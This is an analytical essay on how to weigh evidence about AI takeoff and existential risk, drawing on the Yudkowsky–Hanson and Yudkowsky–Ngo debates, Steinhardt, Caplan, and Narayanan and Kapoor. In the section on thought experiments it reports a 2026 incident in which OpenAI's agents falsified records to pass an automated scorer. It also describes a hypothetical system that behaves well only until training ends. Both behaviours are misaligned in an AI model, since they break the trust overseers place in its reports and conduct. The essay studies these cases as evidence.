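Taking the outside view means predicting from how similar cases turned out, while taking the inside view means working out how this case will unfold. In Yudkowsky's example, we could predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock because other people who drank it died. We could also study his biochemistry and predict that the poison will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles, even if we have never seen that happen.

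Yudkowsky thought the inside and outside views suited different problems. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before its launch because they could predict each part of the problem precisely. A family planning a new kitchen should ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, because people are usually too optimistic about such work. But when the causes of a pattern change, people who use the outside view end up arguing about which past cases are similar. For these situations, he proposed a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster pictures the causes at work and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favour one side.

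Yudkowsky was sure that progress would speed up if much faster minds replaced human engineers, but he would not claim that its doubling time would halve. The conclusion that progress would speed up is much weaker than foom, and Hanson's growth economists could accept it.

Yudkowsky defended foom's short timescale as an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold only because people have misjudged what is normal. He gave the example of a man who thought his chance of winning the lottery was fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. Telling this man that he will lose may sound like a daring forecast, but it follows from counting the tickets. Yudkowsky argued that a week seems short only to humans, since a computer can do an enormous number of calculations in that time. He saw no reason for an AI's takeoff to fall in the narrow range between a week and a century.

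An estimate of how long an AI takeoff would last shouldn't treat all timescales as equally likely when we know something about the process. Yudkowsky's argument does this in a version he called "pretty naive". There are about 61 powers of ten between the Planck time, an extremely short interval used in physics, and the age of the universe, and fewer than four of them lie between a week and a century. If every power of ten were equally likely, a takeoff would have about a 6 percent chance of lasting between a week and a century. The same calculation gives a 6 percent chance that a house takes between a week and a century to build, even though we know that builders work at human speed and that concrete needs time to set. AI development also has slow steps, such as training runs that last months, so the argument can work only for an AI whose improvement no longer depends on anything slow.

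He also suggested ways to check one's own confidence. He would ask himself what he thought he knew and why, whether he worried about having to explain away a failed prediction, and how indignant he would be if events contradicted his argument. These questions can reveal that someone is less sure than they claim, but not that a confident person is right, because people can be just as indignant about mistaken beliefs.

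### Both rules applied to AI research

Each man had a simple model of what happens when researchers run on computers. In Yudkowsky's, chips double in speed after a fixed amount of the researchers' working time, and the researchers always run on the latest chips. Let τ be the working time they experience and *t* the calendar time, both measured in units of the time chips ordinarily take to become *e* (about 2.7) times faster. Then *dτ/dt = e^τ*, so τ = −ln(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1. If chips ordinarily double in speed every 18 months, the first doubling takes 13 months, the next 6.5 and the one after that 3.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 26 months. Yudkowsky expected this acceleration to last only as long as Moore's law would otherwise have continued.

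Hanson's model, from an earlier paper of his, used a standard theory in which productivity rises with practice. The model's machines made labour cheaper, but Yudkowsky complained that none of them thought faster than a person. Hanson replied that economists usually begin with a single quantity for labour that combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky answered that speed and numbers have different effects, since nine women can't have a baby in one month. This is a fair objection to the simplest growth models, because a thousand researchers working at once may duplicate one another's work, which one researcher thinking a thousand times faster can avoid.

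Yudkowsky also asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as vetted. Hanson later said that specialists in growth were in the best position to judge. Yudkowsky was reluctant to defer to them because all their experience was with humans. Neither answer gives an outsider a way to apply the rule. Both men had applied familiar mathematics to conditions nobody had observed. Hanson's better objection was that Yudkowsky's equation included one strong feedback loop but left out diminishing returns and everything else that might slow progress.

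In 2013 Hanson restated his position as a starting probability. He wrote that dozens of factors had affected growth over the last few million years, but growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times. If there had been 60 such factors and each speed-up had a single cause, a new factor would have a 5 percent chance of causing another. This figure depends on how finely the forecaster divides history into factors, which is the reference-class problem again, but it explains why Hanson wasn't impressed merely because AI could do something new.

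Hanson also said that existing ideas about growth should mostly shape ideas about AI only "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, mostly because of AI, may be early evidence of such growth. If so, Hanson's rule allows the new measurements to influence which concepts people use. Yudkowsky's rule correctly gave the direction of the change, but no one could have used it to determine whether to expect a doubling or a thousandfold increase.

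Economists have since followed Hanson's advice to use vetted theory by adapting their growth models to AI research. In these models, progress can either slow or accelerate, depending on quantities such as the returns to research. The models therefore don't clearly rule out an intelligence explosion, and economists still need to measure those quantities.

### Whether a deep theory owes predictions

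In 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo discussed the related question of whether a theory that seems deep enough can be trusted before it has successfully predicted new cases. Their main example was expected utility theory, which describes an agent that assigns a value to each possible outcome and chooses the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Suppose one crop will earn a farmer £100 in any weather, while another will earn £300 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 40 percent, the riskier crop will earn £120 on average, so a farmer who values only money should plant it.

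Yudkowsky used expected utility theory to argue that very capable AI systems would pursue goals efficiently and be hard to correct. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, he defended recursive self-improvement and the pursuit of goals as useful abstractions for the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least harder to apply than Yudkowsky believed. Ngo accepted for the sake of argument that the theory was deep and fundamental, but he thought such theories usually turn out to have many unexpected applications, and he wanted to see some for this one. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what Ngo meant by this, especially for such simple structures. He gave the example of addition, which nobody doubts just because it makes no surprising predictions.

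Addition shows that a theory can be certain without a record of advance predictions, but also that certainty about a theory does not tell us where it applies. A litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes slightly less than two litres. This doesn't refute arithmetic, but someone who used addition to predict the volume would get the wrong answer. Ngo could therefore accept every theorem about expected utility and still ask whether trained AI systems resemble the agents in the theorems.

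Thermodynamics is a better example of a deep theory that has proved reliable in new cases. An engine that runs on heat at 600 kelvin in surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work. If an inventor reports an efficiency of 60 percent, a physicist will look for a hidden source of energy before giving up the theory. This is reasonable because the limit follows from laws that physicists have tested in many other ways. Expected utility theory gives no comparable figure for how stubbornly an AI will pursue its goals.

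In response to the discussion, one of the theory's defenders did make an advance prediction about bacteria. A cell may be able to turn chemical A into B, B into C, and, by using energy, C back into A. The theory implies that we can give each chemical a value so that the cell blocks any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If the first two reactions run, B must be worth at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B. If the third runs too, A must be worth at least as much as C plus the energy used. These conditions can all hold only if the energy is worth nothing. The theory therefore predicts that a cell that needs energy will not run the whole cycle.

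A critic worried that the theory could survive any result, because its defenders could always say that a wasteful cell was getting some hidden benefit, such as a faster response to change. A defender answered that biologists could look for the benefit, and that not finding one would be strong evidence against the theory. The prediction is therefore testable, but a successful test would mainly show that natural selection removes waste from cells. It would be much weaker evidence about AI systems, which developers produce by different methods and in far less time.

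Other readers thought Ngo was asking for a shortcut, and that a critic should name an important difference between an AI and the agents in the theory and show that it undermines the conclusion. That demand is fair once someone has explained why the theory should apply to AI. But if the explanation rests on a person's skill at recognising good theories, and that person can't describe the skill, critics have nothing specific to examine.

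Yudkowsky gave credit for advance predictions. When he and Ngo discussed whose view the language model GPT-3 supported, Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about it. He did not think GPT-3 was enough to show that a much larger model of the same design would match a human. Ngo then asked what Yudkowsky had predicted in advance between 2008 and 2015. The question was reasonable, because a person who counts successful forecasts in favour of a rival's theory should also count them when judging his own.

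### Thought experiments and intuitions as evidence

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, described a similar division among AI researchers in his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI*. Those who take what he calls the engineering approach start with current systems and look for problems that already exist or are likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach start with very advanced systems and use thought experiments, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, without knowing many of the technical details. Steinhardt thought each group could learn from the other.

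Steinhardt argued that more of the same thing can produce new behaviour. A few extra cars barely affect an empty road but can jam a busy one. If AI systems also change in kind as they grow, a forecaster who studies only current ones will miss something. He therefore used several anchors, or things that a future system might resemble, including current AI systems, humans, and thought experiments about an ideal optimiser.

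Current AI systems, people and thought experiments can each be used to correct conclusions drawn from the others. AI systems in 2022 needed far more examples than people to learn many skills, but people show that faster learning is possible. A thought experiment can suggest that a system which understands its training might behave well only until the training ends, but it can't establish how likely developers are to build such a system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents falsified records because they expected an automated scorer to inspect them. The incident partly resembles the thought experiment and gives it some support, but it also corrects the account of the motive, since the agents were seeking a passing score rather than lasting power.

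Intuitions may deserve some weight too, if they have good causes. *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who told Luke Muehlhauser that he and his colleagues at the institute where Yudkowsky worked held certain intuitions very strongly and then found arguments for them. Goertzel said that "the puppet-master of intuition" pulls the strings of reason. A commenter on the same post proposed asking what caused the intuition. It should count in favour of the claim if its cause would be evidence when stated carefully, and against the claim if the cause is something people would normally disregard.

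A chess master's feeling that a position is lost is evidence, even if she can't explain it, because she has seen thousands of positions and learned how the games ended. Nobody has comparable experience of machines taking over the world. An engineer who has watched many AI projects may have useful intuitions about whether the next one will work, but has much less basis for intuitions about whether it will lead to human extinction. Intuitions that come from films about robots, or from having always lived in a world without them, deserve little weight on either side.

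### Burden of proof

Thorstad argued that claims of extremely fast growth need extraordinary evidence. In terms of probability, this means that a reader who gives a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance would reach even odds only with evidence about 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This evidence can accumulate. Seven independent pieces, each three times as likely if the claim is true, are together more than 2,000 times as likely, but seven articles that repeat one argument are not independent.

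How much evidence a claim needs depends on what the claim is. Thorstad's standard suits a model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. It would be too demanding for the claim that AI will make AI research twice as fast for a few years, because that doesn't require growth to keep accelerating for long. People who argue for foom sometimes move between these claims, but evidence for the milder one is not enough to support the stronger one.

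The economist Bryan Caplan took a stricter view on Econlib (2013). He wrote that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination, and his position on superintelligence was "I'll believe it when I see it." He noted that people with high IQs do not usually get more intelligent as adults, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and argued that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. He agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would probably arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

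Caplan's readers replied that clever people can't rewrite their own brains, whereas an AI might be able to change its own program. They also pointed out that a process can level off far above the human level. One asked whether Caplan would have said the same about the first atomic bomb or would have fled Hiroshima. By 1945 physicists did not have to rely on imagination alone, because they had already measured a chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. Someone who waited to see a city destroyed before believing the bomb would work would have been ignoring the evidence from the bomb's parts.

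Caplan's rule is too strict if only a takeover itself counts as observation, because no warning could then meet it before the takeover happened. The rule is more useful if measurements of the separate steps toward a takeover also count. Researchers can now observe how much AI helps with research, whether AI agents break rules and how quickly rivals catch up.

The claim that nothing unusual will happen is also a prediction. Someone who says that the economy will grow at its present rate for another century is ruling out both faster growth and a collapse. Hanson accepted that even his own series of growth modes might not continue. Some people predicted that AI would have no noticeable effect on the pace of AI research, and METR's estimate counts against that prediction.

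The burden of proof should depend on how much a claim rules out and how well past evidence supports it. A takeoff lasting exactly two weeks is a very narrow prediction, and so is a century of economic growth between 2 and 3 percent a year. The claim that growth will change somehow is much easier to defend, but it gives governments little guidance, and defending it doesn't support a more dramatic claim.

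### Standards for belief and standards for action

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of many past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact because they understand how asteroids move. Narayanan and Kapoor found neither suitable past cases nor a reliable theory for extinction by AI. That leaves forecasters with personal judgements, and their success in predicting ordinary events doesn't show that they can estimate the chance of such rare ones.

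This is a strong objection to treating any particular number as a measurement. Carlsmith's 5 percent and his reviewers' estimates, which ranged from far lower to far higher, all rested on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that governments owe citizens reasons they can examine before imposing burdensome restrictions on them. A minister who closes an industry because one group of experts puts the risk at 10 percent, while another puts it at 0.1 percent, has not given such reasons.

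A policy can depend on a probability even if nobody writes one down. Suppose, for illustration, that AI might cause a disaster costing $50 trillion, and that a $5 billion testing programme would cut the chance of it by a tenth. The programme is worth the money if the chance of disaster is above 0.1 percent. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower or the programme less effective, even if it refuses to estimate the risk.

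Some choices also don't require a precise estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 percent and the concerned group's was 20 percent. On those figures, both groups should support the $5 billion programme. If a programme with the same effect cost $500 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 10 percent, so the groups would disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much more damaging to expensive policies whose value depends on which estimate is right. It also applies to the assumed one-tenth reduction, which somebody would have to justify.

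Hanson suggested a way for a government to act without choosing a single number. In the foom debate, he compared AI developers with pit bull owners, who should be allowed to keep their dogs only if they can pay for the harm the dogs might do. Developers could show they can pay by buying insurance, and worried insurers would test the systems and slow development where necessary. This might work for moderate accidents, but it can't fully cover extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Yudkowsky also feared that insurers would badly underestimate the danger of new AI systems.

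The standard should also depend on who bears the consequences of acting. A researcher who devotes her own career to studying an unlikely danger needs little agreement from others. Good intentions and strong personal confidence are not enough to justify a decision that removes everyone else's choice. Hanson gave foom less than a 1 percent chance and was still glad that someone was studying it. But he warned that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world, even for everyone's benefit, would look like an act of war to people who thought it might succeed.

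### What agreement about evidence settles

People can agree about a piece of evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose two readers assess the compounding premise, that improvements in AI speed up further improvements by enough to outweigh diminishing returns. One initially gives it a 10 percent chance and the other 50 percent. They then learn something that both consider three times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. These numbers are illustrative.

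Under Bayes' rule, each reader multiplies their odds by three. The first reader's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 percent. The other's go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the difference between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50. The table shows the effect of more independent evidence of the same strength.

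| Pieces of evidence | Reader who starts at 10% | Reader who starts at 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 21 points |
| 4 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

Enough shared evidence would bring the readers' estimates close together, but only if each piece adds something new and the readers agree on how strongly it favours the premise. If the more sceptical reader thinks METR's finding about Anthropic is only 1.2 times as likely when the premise is true, perhaps because a temporary speed-up would look much the same, that reader's estimate rises from 10 percent to about 12 percent instead of 25.

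The readers also don't have to agree on a probability to agree on what to do. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the premise has at least a 20 percent chance of being true. The readers disagree about the measure at first, but after the first piece of evidence both put the probability above 20 percent and support it. If a more expensive measure is worthwhile only above 60 percent, both readers reject it at first, and the same evidence leads them to disagree because it brings only one of them above that threshold.
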